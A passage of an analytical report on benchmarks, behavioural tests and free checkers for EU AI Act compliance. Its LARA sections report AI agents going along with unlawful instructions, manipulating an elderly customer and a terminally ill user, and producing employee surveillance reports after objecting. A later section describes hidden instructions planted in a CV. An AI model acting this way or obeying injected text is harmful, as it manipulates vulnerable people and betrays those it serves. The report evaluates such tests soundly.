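| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.592 | +0.492 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.625 | −0.108 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.658 | −0.192 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.692 | +0.258 |
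| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

The paper's text reports the lowest average error for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its table shows a slightly lower one for GPT-5. Over 120 excerpts, GPT-5 was off by a total of 54 points and Gemini by 55.

The published figures also imply that GPT-5's squared differences from the experts' scores were smaller than Gemini's. Gemini still has the higher kappa because its scores were more spread out, which increases the disagreement expected by chance. There is little reason to rank either model above the other.

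Gemini, a general-purpose model with no special training on the task, matched the median exactly on 72 excerpts and was never more than two points away. Models trained for legal work did worse. Saul-54B reached a kappa of 0.596, and the much smaller Saul-7B reached only 0.183.

#### Lenient models and a harsher prompt

On average, five of the ten models were more lenient than the median and five were stricter. o3 mini was by far the most lenient. It scored 54% of the excerpts above the median and only 2% below it. A company that used it to check compliance would often get false reassurance.

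The team tried to correct GPT-4o's leniency by telling it to be critical and "harsh but fair" instead of "rigorous but fair". Its average lean fell from +0.458 to +0.125, but its agreement with the experts also fell, from a kappa of 0.775 to 0.722. With the original prompt, GPT-4o's overestimates of compliance totaled 61 points and its underestimates totaled 6. With the harsh prompt, the totals were 46 and 31. The harsh prompt reduced the overestimates but increased the underestimates by more, and the average lean shrank partly because the two offset each other.

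In another trial, GPT-4o received the article's number instead of its text. Its kappa dropped to 0.654, still higher than o3 mini's with the text. GPT-4o may have learned the Act in training. The excerpts may also reveal much of the answer, as when SafeRoute's provider writes openly about the "underrepresentation" of poorer neighbourhoods.

#### Newer models

No one appears to have published *AIReg-Bench* results for 2026 models, which may well score higher. In the closest study, by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra turned the Act's articles into requirements for particular systems, and five experts and Claude Opus 5.5 then rated 37 of them. On correctness and completeness, Claude agreed with the majority of the experts on all 37.

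A judge that approved every requirement would have done almost as well, because the majority approved nearly all of them. The task also differed from judging a system's compliance, because the raters only compared each requirement with the wording of the Act.

### A median is easier to match than a colleague

Gemini's kappa of 0.863 measures its agreement with the median of the annotators' judgments, while the annotators' alpha of 0.651 measures their agreement with each other. The median removes many of the individual quirks and slips that affect alpha. For this reason, and because kappa and alpha are different coefficients, the two figures do not show that Gemini agrees with lawyers better than lawyers agree with each other.

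SafeRoute, which the annotators scored 2, 3 and 3, illustrates the effect. The gaps between pairs of annotators are 1, 1 and 0, or 0.67 on average. Gemini's score of 3 differs from the individual annotators' scores by 0.33 on average but matches their median.

A fairer comparison measures the model and a human against the same target. The team did this with the alternative annotator test, using 60 excerpts and three annotators. They set aside one annotator and checked, for each excerpt, whether the model's score or that annotator's was closer to the scores of the other two, then repeated this for the other annotators.

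Gemini passed the test against all three annotators, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed against two. The other seven passed against none. GPT-4o, for example, has a respectable kappa of 0.775, but the test doesn't support replacing any of the annotators with it. Gemini's result is the paper's best evidence that a model can do this work about as well as a legally trained person, though three annotators are too few to represent the legal profession.

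In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) compared their own compliance checker with three legal experts, who rated how badly sections of AI documentation violated articles of the Act and of California's privacy law. The experts' intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.594. Adding the checker as a fourth rater raised it to 0.625, and the researchers conclude from this that the checker behaves like a stable additional rater. But some versions of this measure rise whenever a panel gains a comparable member. If they used such a version, a fourth rater as consistent as the three experts would have raised the correlation to about 0.66.

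### Agreement is not legal correctness

As with regenold's answer key, a model could match every annotator and still be wrong about the law. For example, according to a summary the team had Gemini write of the annotators' comments on Article 12, they often marked systems down for not logging the AI's intermediate decision-making steps. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, and it doesn't mention intermediate steps. A court might decide that recording the inputs and the result is enough for many systems. If so, the annotators were too strict, and a model that learned to agree with them would be too.

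The scores also provide little evidence about legal reasoning. Finck (2026), in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, argues that no existing benchmark can evaluate whether models perform doctrinal legal reasoning, the interpretive core of legal work. A model could give SafeRoute a 3 because it has analysed the intended purpose, or because the excerpt mixes favourable and unfavourable details. *AIReg-Bench* includes written explanations from both annotators and models that could be compared, but the team's results compare only the scores.

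The team acknowledges much of this, and says it used a scale instead of a yes-or-no label, and collected three scores per excerpt, because compliance judgments are subjective. These are sensible precautions, and publishing every individual score lets others study the disputes that the median hides, but they cannot settle which side of a dispute is right.

The team supports its use of synthetic documents by citing their plausibility scores and the lawyer who helped improve the prompts, and it invites companies to publish anonymised real documentation. It also warns that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a favourable judgment from a model. The benchmark does not test for this, because its fictional providers describe their systems' faults candidly.

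The researchers call the benchmark a starting point for tracking progress and a snapshot of compliance assessment in September 2025. They say it doesn't show that models are ready for legal practice. They suggest giving models the harmonised standards once these exist. The excerpts would then need new annotations, because the annotators scored them without any standards. Otherwise a model that correctly applied a new standard on bias testing could lose points for disagreeing with annotators who had never seen it.

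## Tests of how models themselves behave under the Act's rules

A model that can explain why the Act bans a practice may still help with it when a manager asks. Some researchers therefore test how models behave instead of how well they explain the law. The test's designers must then decide which replies count against a model, although the Act's rules are mostly about providers and deployers, with little about replies.

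### COMPL-AI

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad attempt to test models' behaviour against the Act's rules. The team, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, published its tests of twelve language models in October 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied.

They started from six of the seven ethical principles in Recital 27, including transparency and fairness. They left out accountability, which the recital names without explaining. A recital cannot create duties, so the team searched the articles and annexes for passages that fitted each principle and rewrote them as 18 technical requirements. They found or built benchmarks for 12 of these. They derived no requirement from human oversight, because it depends on how people deploy a system and the team tested only models.

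Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The team turned this into a requirement that a model must not claim to be human. They generated 74 yes/no questions, some deliberately misleading, to which the right answer is always "no". A model's score is the share it gets right. Yi-34B scored 0.36, so it got about 47 questions wrong.

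It is reasonable to test whether a chatbot denies being human when asked, though a program that answered "no" to everything would get a perfect score. But this isn't quite the duty in Article 50(1), which is to inform people that they are dealing with an AI. A company can do that with a notice above the chat window, whatever the model says when asked, while a chatbot that admits to being a machine only when asked leaves everyone else uninformed.

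#### What the averages hide

The team converted every result to a number between 0 and 1 and averaged these numbers with equal weights, reasoning that the Act does not rank its requirements. The table shows half of the models and some of the requirements.

| Model | Overall | Resistance to attacks | Disclosure of AI | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
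| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Yi-34B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Yi-34B and Qwen1.5-72B have the same overall score, although Yi-34B did far worse at disclosing that it was a machine. The overall score is an average, so good results elsewhere can offset this weakness. But a provider that breaches Article 50 cannot excuse the breach by showing that its model resists attacks.

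The overall scores also include a 0 for every model on traceability, because none watermarked its text, and a 1 for every model on privacy. The perfect privacy score means only that the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any model. Without access to the training data, the team had to guess which people's details a model might have seen. They had a similar problem with copyright, which they tested by checking whether models had memorised passages from well-known books. Article 53 requires a provider to have a copyright policy, which testers cannot check by prompting a model.

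Guldimann and colleagues could not measure two requirements because they found no adequate tool for testing how well a model's output can be explained and no agreed technical definition of corrigibility. The missing definition may not matter much legally, because they took corrigibility from Article 7, which lists what the Commission considers when it adds uses to Annex III and places no obligations on providers. They had benchmarks for training data but no access to the data. The other four requirements, such as energy use and a general description of the model, call for forms and summaries instead of tests.

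The team acknowledges that nobody can convert the scores into findings of compliance until standards exist. They still conclude that no model they examined was fully compliant, mainly because companies disclosed so little about training. That may have been a fair prediction, but they based it on missing documents rather than the benchmarks, and the duties for general-purpose models did not apply for another ten months. A Commission spokesperson called the project a "first step", according to The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations*.

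#### The later version

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the suite and publish new results on a leaderboard. In the project's repository, *COMPL-AI*, they warn against comparing old and new scores, even on the same benchmark. Among other changes, models now write out their answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas the old software read the probability the model assigned to each option.

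The repository lists 27 benchmarks. Nine measure general capabilities such as mathematics and programming, and none measures privacy, copyright or watermarking. Dropping tests that every model passes or fails makes sense, but it leaves the principle of privacy and data governance without a benchmark. The developers plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the general-purpose AI code of practice.

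INSAIT also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with COMPL-AI. These models produced less toxic text than the Llama and Qwen models they were built on, and INSAIT describes low toxicity as an important part of compliance with the Act. But no article of the Act sets a limit on toxic text. Guldimann and colleagues derived the toxicity requirement from one of the ethical principles and two other recitals.

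Other scores are even less closely connected to the Act. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) presents a "Safe AI Certificate" that grades 17 models on criteria such as endorsement of democracy, "in conformity with the EU AI Act". The Act doesn't require a model to endorse democracy, and the certificate has no legal effect. EuroSafeAI labels its data preliminary.

### Which risks the usual benchmarks miss

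The COMPL-AI team began with the law and looked for benchmarks that fitted it, whereas Matteo Prandi and colleagues began *Bench-2-CoP* with six existing benchmarks, five of which appear in the reports of large AI companies. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify all 194,955 questions by the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that the code of practice lists as possible sources of systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but it gives far more detail than Article 55 about what a provider should look for. Gemini agreed well with human experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

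The code does not link these categories to its four systemic risks, so the researchers then decided which categories contribute to each risk. The table's last column leaves out the broader categories, such as bias and general lawlessness.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Reported coverage | Closest to the risk itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
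| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 |

The figure of 88.2% badly overstates how much testing there is for manipulation. Most of the questions it counts are classified as tests of hallucination, and most of those come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The classification treats a wrong answer to an exam question as a hallucination, and hallucination as a component of manipulation, so even a chemistry question counts as a test of whether a model manipulates people. The researchers also added the categories together even though a question can belong to several, so they counted some questions more than once.

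The questions on loss of control have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Of these 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human values. These mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model with that knowledge may still lie.

None of the questions tested whether a model evades human oversight, copies or improves itself, automates AI research, or colludes with other AI systems. This is the more reliable finding because moderate errors in classification would not change it much.

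Prandi and colleagues show that a provider could not meet Article 55 by running these six benchmarks and filing the results. They do not show that nobody tests for these risks, because they left out specialised tests and point out that companies commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

### LARA puts agents in unlawful situations

Exam questions also show little about what a model will do when it has access to a company's email. The Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, built a simulation called LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents) to test this. It published the tool on 27 May 2026 with results for twelve models, described in *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance*.

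LARA has ten scenarios, four based on the GDPR and six on the AI Act. The model under test gets a job, instructions and simulated tools such as email, calendars and customer records. Another model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up what the tools return. It steers the conversation towards a situation where the tested model can finish its task only by breaking a particular provision. If the tested model resists, the auditor applies more pressure and can read that model's internal reasoning to work out how.

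Three judge models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversation and the legal text and decide whether the model complied with the law. All three were also among the models tested. Human experts, including lawyers, reviewed the verdicts, of which there were at least 3,000, and agreed with 96.7% of them.

Aithos made the most important legal decisions earlier, when it wrote the scenarios. Each one assumes that completing the task breaks a specific provision, so the judges mostly have to establish whether the model completed it. Two of the provisions did not yet apply when Aithos published the results. The duty to disclose AI applied from August 2026, and the AI Omnibus has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, until December 2027 at the earliest.

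Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average compliance rate, at 54%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the lowest, at 7%. Models broke the Article 5 prohibitions in 80% of runs. In two scenarios, one about an elderly customer and one about employees' emotions, no model passed any run.

Neither Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds*, nor Raconteur, in *AI agents consistently violate EU law*, quotes a reply from the companies whose models Aithos tested. Raconteur interviewed Kevin Schawinski, whose company Modulos sells AI governance software. He argued that a language model "is not a lawful or unlawful thing" and that the failure lies in deploying one without controls. He has a commercial reason to say so, but Aithos takes much the same view of liability in its report, which holds the organisation providing or deploying an agent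 liable, not the company offering the language model.

LARA therefore comes closer to testing "law-following AI". LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) uses the term both for agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, and for a proposal to require such behaviour by law. The AI Act contains no such general requirement.

### Is the engagement report illegal?

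In the scenario about emotions, an engineering team leader asks an AI assistant for an overview of how engaged each employee is, based on workplace communications. Every model produced one. The version of *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* on the forum LessWrong describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 objected, warned the team leader and then produced the overview anyway. Aithos classes this as a breach of Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work.

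Read literally, the ban could cover the report. The ban's wording isn't restricted to particular kinds of data, and assessing who seems frustrated or demoralised means inferring emotions. It is less clear whether assessing "engagement" does, since an assistant might measure it by how quickly people answer messages.

The narrower reading seems stronger, though. Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as faces or voices. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices apply the same limit to the workplace ban and exclude sentiment analysis of written text from it. The Court of Justice could still prefer the literal reading, but an engagement report based on emails probably does not breach Article 5(1)(f), so LARA's answer key is probably wrong.

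In an example from Desmarais that is further from the ban, a user asked Claude which employees were likely to resign, based on their performance and leave requests, and got a ranking on the third attempt. LARA counted this as emotion inference too, although performance and leave requests are not biometric data and a plan to resign is not obviously an emotion.

The report could still be unlawful for other reasons. An employer needs a legal basis under the GDPR to search employees' messages for this purpose. A system intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour is also on the Annex III list, so it could be high-risk once Article 6 applies. If the employer used a general assistant in this way, Article 25 might make the employer its provider.

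Small changes to the facts alter the result under Article 5(1)(f), and they don't always alter the model's grade:

| Situation | What the model does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A team leader requests an engagement report based on emails | Writes it | Probably no breach |
| A team leader requests a report on stress based on faces in video calls | Writes it | The employer is probably in breach |
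| The same report, from a system intended for medical reasons | Writes it | The exception may apply |
| A company sells a system for detecting employees' stress from their faces | Refuses in a test | The company may be in breach by selling it |

Even in the clearest case of a breach, the employer is the one using a prohibited system. The software company is responsible if it put the system on the market or into service for that purpose. The laboratory that trained the underlying model has separate duties, which do not expressly include refusing such requests.

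#### The customer on a pension

In the other scenario that no model passed, an elderly woman is worried about routine notifications on her device, and the company has instructed its agent to offer upgrades to every customer. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that the woman's daughter might contribute the extra €13, adding, "That's a very normal thing for a daughter to do."

This is unpleasant, and consumer law may well prohibit it. But pressure on a vulnerable person breaches Article 5(1)(b) only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An unnecessary €13 upgrade may not be harmful enough, although a lawyer could point to the customer's small income or to repeated charges.

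The LessWrong version has a much stronger example of a possible breach, this time of the ban on manipulation. GPT-5.4 persuaded a terminally ill user to keep their savings in a 30-year annuity that would leave nothing to their heirs. If a bank's agent did this to a real customer, significant harm would be easy to show.

#### How much the scores depend on two scenarios

Because every model failed every run of the emotion and upgrade scenarios, the models' scores under a different answer key are easy to calculate. The calculation below gives the ten scenarios equal weight.

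| Model | Published score | Without the two scenarios | If both count as compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 48% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 13% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7% | 9% | 27% |

The ranking stays the same, so LARA may still be a good way to compare how readily models go along with questionable instructions. The finding that even the best model breaks the law nearly half the time is less secure, because the same replies would put that rate at about a quarter under the most generous answer key.

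Aithos says the rates do not predict how often agents break the law in real deployments, because the auditor was designed to overcome resistance. The scenarios also cover only situations in which doing the job requires breaking a rule, or is meant to require it. A company whose instructions are lawful will encounter such situations less often.

### Telling a model to obey the law

Critics of the original results asked why a model should follow EU law if nobody had told it to. Aithos reran the scenarios for *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, this time with instructions to follow EU law. The instructions named the jurisdiction, included the relevant provisions and gave examples of breaches, including the patterns in the scenarios. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

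Aithos concludes that deployers "cannot instruct their way to compliance". A reader objected that in most of the scenarios the deployer still orders the illegal act, so the model has contradictory instructions. Another replied that this is realistic, since a company's legal and marketing departments might write different parts of the instructions. Both have a point. A company that wants its agent to stop pressing elderly customers can delete the instruction to sell upgrades to everyone. But it can't delete an employee's request, as in the emotion scenario, so the model's willingness to refuse matters more there. A company could also require a person to approve certain actions or use another program to block them, but the experiment included no such safeguards.

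Mentioning the fines in a model's instructions may make it less likely to comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of twelve models working as procurement chatbots, found that stating a penalty can turn an obligation into a calculation that favours breaking the rule. The study tested environmental regulations, not the AI Act. It also found that the models' benchmark scores were poor predictors of whether they complied.

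Aithos also compared the models' conduct with their makers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 did something Anthropic's policy forbids in 2% of runs, and Grok 4.3 did something xAI's policy forbids in 79%. AI judges produced these figures without human correction, and most such policies bind the customer rather than the model. Still, a difference this large would matter to a company choosing a model.

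### Good behaviour is not compliance either

A provider could breach the Act even if its model refused every unlawful request, for example by not publishing the summary of training content that Article 53 requires. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. Even if Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had scored 100% in LARA, Moonshot would still have needed to publish a summary.

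The model in the bank's screening tool might pass every fairness benchmark, but the software company would still need a risk management process, logs and technical documentation once the high-risk rules apply. Passing might not even show that the tool is fair. One of COMPL-AI's fairness tests measures whether a model's guesses about people's income depend on their sex, which is quite different from ranking applicants for a bank job.

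### What the tests can contribute under Articles 15 and 55

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and security, so it regulates how the system itself behaves. General benchmark scores are weak evidence because they measure the model without the rest of the product. The benchmarks' methods are more useful. To test robustness, Guldimann and colleagues rephrased exam questions and added spelling mistakes to them. The software company could do the same with CVs and check whether the ranking changes when an applicant misspells a word or describes the same experience differently.

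Their tests of resistance to attacks are just as easy to adapt. An applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's output, and a tool that followed the hidden instruction in half of all attempts would clearly struggle to meet that requirement. It's much harder to say whether one success in a thousand would be acceptable. Until a harmonised standard sets a threshold, the company would have to justify its own.

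Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A poor result does not in itself breach this duty, but failing to test might. LARA is a form of adversarial testing that covers a tendency the code of practice calls lawlessness. *Bench-2-CoP* found that fewer than 1% of existing test questions cover it.

LARA's results remain relevant to providers even if some of the legal labels are wrong, because the conversations show what a model did and lawyers can judge them again under a different reading of the Act. One sale of an unnecessary upgrade is hardly a systemic risk. But if a model uses the same methods on vulnerable people across many products, the provider would have good reason to include this behavior in its assessment of manipulation risks and to test whether its safeguards reduce it.

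## Audits of compliance checkers

A company that wants to know how the Act treats its product is more likely to start with a free compliance checker than with a benchmark. These tools take a description or evidence of an AI system and report which duties apply or whether the system meets them. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues audited twelve public checkers in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). They report that one of the twelve, on a website about the Act run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

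### Twelve tools and six products

The team found 45 tools through Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store for custom chatbots. They dropped tools that the public could not access, gave only general information, seemed to have few users or relied on a draft of the Act. The remaining 12 fall into four types.

| Type | Tools | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 | Each answer determines the next question |
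| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | Every user answers the same questions |
| Chatbot | 2 | The user describes the system or answers questions in a chat |
| Technical analysis | 2 | The tool evaluates a model's test results or documentation |

The two technical tools are COMPL-AI, which scores models on benchmarks, and AI Compliance Verifier, which derives checklists from the Act and looks for missing items in a model's documentation.

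Tao and colleagues then wrote fact sheets for six products, each meant to lead to a different part of the Act.

| Product | Company's role | Intended category |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | Deployer | Prohibited |
| CV screening for recruitment | Provider | High-risk |
| Chatbot for an online shop | Deployer | Transparency duties |
| General-purpose model sold through an interface for developers | Provider | General-purpose model |
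| Email spam filter | Deployer | Minimal risk |
| Model used only for research | Provider | Outside the Act |

They entered the facts into the eight questionnaires, which gave them 48 reports to analyse. They left the other four tools out of this part because the tools' output was too different to compare.

The researchers answered the questions themselves, knowing which category each product was meant to illustrate. Ordinary users find the questions difficult to answer. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) tested their own branching questionnaire with 78 employees of a large international company. They watched eleven of the employees classify real AI systems. Several answered the questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse the product, although the questions concerned its intended use. Of the other 67, who used the questionnaire unobserved,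 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether the product laws in Annex I require a third party to assess the product.

### The Commission's own checker

One of the six branching questionnaires is the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*. The Commission describes it as a beta version and says it will help users understand which rules may apply to them. The Czech Telecommunication Office points out that its results are neither legal advice nor an official position of the Commission.

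The law firm ZwillGen tried the AI Act Compliance Checker and found it useful for people who already understand their system well (*The EU’s AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer*, 2025). But users must work out whether they are providers or deployers, and whether they have a general-purpose model or a system, which ZwillGen says are the questions its clients need most help with. The tool also apparently counts something as an AI system only if the user ticks every element of the legal definition, so if a user is unsure about one element and leaves it unticked, the tool can class their system as outside the Act's scope.

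### Which articles the checkers cover

Tao and colleagues examined whether each tool's questions or results cover 18 articles of the Act. The table shows most of them.

| Subject | Article | Tools out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 5 | 10 |
| High-risk classification | 6 | 10 |
| Transparency | 50 | 9 |
| Models with systemic risk | 51 | 9 |
| Duties of model providers | 53 | 7 |
| Duties of high-risk providers | 16 | 6 |
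| Risk management, data, documentation, instructions, human oversight | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 5 each |
| Logs | 12 | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | 4 |
| Duties of high-risk deployers | 26 | 5 |
| Fundamental rights assessment | 27 | 3 |
| Registration | 49 | 3 |

The two tools that omit Articles 5 and 6 are the technical tools. None of the six branching questionnaires covers any of Articles 9 to 15. The company that sells the bank its screening system could therefore learn from a questionnaire that the system is high-risk, but find nothing there about bias testing or logs. The Commission's checker also omitted Article 26, which contains most of the bank's duties.

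Classification suits a questionnaire because the Act's rules already resemble a decision tree. The one that Schnitzer and colleagues built asks, in essence:

1. Does the Act apply to this product, and is it an AI system?
2. Is it intended for a banned practice?
3. Do the laws in Annex I require a third party to assess it, or the product it keeps safe?
4. Is its use listed in Annex III?
5. If so, does an exemption apply, and does the system profile people?

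Separate questions cover Article 50. Someone who knows the product can answer most of the questions with yes or no.

A questionnaire could ask whether the training data are sufficiently representative, as Article 10 requires, but a "yes" would only record the company's own opinion. To check the answer, someone would have to see who is in the data, which groups the company compared and what it found. The answer can also change whenever the company retrains the tool. The technical tools assess this better because they start from documents or test results, although few small companies could prepare these without help.

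However, a tool can easily count as covering an article. The chatbots cover many articles partly because they can discuss nearly any article on request. COMPL-AI counts as covering Article 14, although its developers derived no requirement from human oversight. A gap in coverage is also not always a failure, since TÜV Risk Navigator, for example, is meant only to classify systems. Two annotators decided what counted as coverage and resolved disagreements by discussion, but did not calculate how often they had agreed beforehand.

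The measure also does not detect outdated content. A checker that lists only the eight original prohibitions still counts as covering Article 5, even though it omits the bans that the AI Omnibus added.

### Counting hedges and instructions

To measure how definite the reports are, Tao and colleagues calculated a hedge rate:

hedge rate = sentences with at least one hedge cue ÷ all sentences

Hedge cues are words and phrases that can express doubt or a condition, such as "may". The team used a list of 213, originally compiled for a language-processing competition. For example, the Future of Life Institute checker's report on the general-purpose model includes the warning that "obligations on high risk AI systems may apply directly or indirectly". Across the 48 reports, the average share of sentences containing a cue was 65%. The share was between 13% and 23% in the collections of text for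 which researchers developed the method, but those texts are not compliance reports.

The other measure concerns words such as "must", "should" and "need", which often introduce advice:

loss of specificity = sentences with such a word that are not instructions ÷ all sentences with such a word

The average score was 0.840, where 0 means that all these sentences tell the user what to do and 1 means that none does. AI Act Conformity Check, a tool by a small-business association, produced a report on workplace emotion recognition that says "you need to reconsider your usage" and suggests a different or narrower application. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's checker gave the online shop the sentence "You need to follow these transparency obligations under Article 50, point 2", which names a duty but no steps for meeting it.

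A more serious problem with that sentence is that the duty appears to belong to the company that supplied the chatbot. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output, and the shop in the scenario is a deployer. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that stated the user's role, which makes this kind of mistake hard to notice.

Across all the reports, 220 sentences contained one of the directive words. Of these, 52 were instructions, about 135 stated a duty and about 33 did neither. The high average therefore mostly reflects reports that list duties without explaining how to meet them. That omission is a failure only if the tools' developers promised such explanations.

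| Checker | Hedge rate | Loss of specificity |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV Risk Navigator | 0.339 | 1.000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 0.587 | 0.958 |
| AI Act Conformity Check | 0.674 | 0.542 |
| European Commission | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| Statworx AI Act Quick Check | 0.917 | 1.000 |

### When a hedge is the right answer

Hedges do not seem to reflect legal doubt. The average hedge rate was higher for the spam filter (0.730) than for the CV screening tool (0.494), even though the Commission uses spam filters as an example of minimal risk. Every sentence in the Commission checker's report on the spam filter contained a hedge cue.

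Some of this comes from the method. Statworx's reports average only 3.3 sentences, so a single "may" changes the rate a lot. The detector also counts words regardless of what they mean in context. The emotion recognition report from AI Act Conformity Check has a hedge rate of 1.000, which means every sentence contains a cue, including the one with the instruction to reconsider. The part that Tao and colleagues quote puts the system in the unacceptable category without qualification. The cue was probably "either" or "or", which only introduce the two ways of changing the product.

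A hedge can also be correct because a fact is missing. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treats measuring employees' anxiety as prohibited, unless stress would create a specific danger, for example when employees operate dangerous machines. A checker that has no information about the employees' work can reasonably answer that the practice is prohibited unless this exception applies. It would be better for the checker to ask what the employees do, and it should drop the hedge once the user has answered.

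A checker cannot resolve unsettled law by asking the user more questions. For example, the Commission's draft examples conflict on a CV database that shows recruiters the most relevant CVs first. In such cases, a checker should give both readings and explain the source of the doubt, even though regenold's answer key marks "not necessarily" wrong on two questions of this kind.

The sentence about the general-purpose model is a defective hedge. Whether high-risk duties matter to the model's provider depends on what its customers build, but the sentence omits this and cites a recital instead of an article. It would be better to write that if a customer builds a high-risk system on the model, the two companies need a written agreement under Article 25. That version would probably still count as hedged because of the "if". Tao and colleagues describe their measure as a screening tool, and they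 want reports to state a conclusion, identify the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer.

### A ban without its conditions

TÜV Risk Navigator has the lowest hedge rate of the eight questionnaires, but it contains one of the clearest mistakes. It lists "real-time biometric identification" as a prohibited practice, and a user who selects this gets the result "prohibited" immediately. To continue, the user has to select "none of the practices mentioned", even if the product identifies people in real time.

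The Act's ban is much narrower. Article 5(1)(h), as published by the compliance company Prighter, prohibits the use of such systems "in publicly accessible spaces for the purposes of law enforcement", with exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only if every condition is met, and classifies the system as high-risk otherwise.

TÜV's question does not distinguish between a supermarket and the police, although this ban treats them differently. If a supermarket compares shoppers' faces with pictures of people it has previously caught stealing, the ban does not apply because the supermarket is acting for itself and not for the police. Privacy law may still prevent the practice. If the police install facial recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people, the ban applies unless the search qualifies for an exception. *Prohibited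 practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, uses almost the same example.

The article's text alone proves this is a mistake, because no court could ignore its words about law enforcement. Another questionnaire, from the company trail, includes both the public place and law enforcement in its question.

The text doesn't settle every case, though. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes activities carried out on behalf of the police. If the supermarket used a list supplied by the police and alerted them to every match, lawyers could disagree about whether it was acting on their behalf. Lawyers could also disagree about how long a delay has to be before identification is no longer "real-time". A checker that chose one defensible reading would not be provably wrong, although it should mention the other.

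### A chatbot that changed its answer

EU AI Act Insight, one of the two chatbots, is a custom version of ChatGPT. Tao and colleagues gave it the same prompt with two underlying models. It classified the system as prohibited with GPT-4o and as high-risk with GPT-5, the classification the researchers consider correct.

Someone who had never read Article 5 could see that the answers contradicted each other, because the same use of a system cannot be both banned and allowed under conditions. If the prompt contained all the relevant facts, at least one answer was false; otherwise, the chatbot should have asked for the missing facts. The researchers still had to compare the facts with the law to find out which answer was right.

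The study shows one answer from each model. A chatbot's answers can also vary between runs with the same model, so it would take repeated runs to establish how much of the difference came from the change of model. Whatever the cause, a company that abandoned its product because of the first answer could not reconstruct why unless it had saved the conversation and recorded the model.

In another conversation, a chatbot first answered "prohibited" and switched to "high-risk" when the user objected. The user was right, so the switch improved the answer. A proper test would also have users object to correct answers, since a chatbot that gives in to every objection will eventually give a company the answer it wants even when that answer is wrong.

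### Auditing without an answer key

Tao and colleagues did not set a definitive legal answer for every output because, they explain, which provisions apply depends on detailed facts, the context of use and possible exceptions. In the emotion recognition scenario, for example, a medical or safety purpose could reverse the result.

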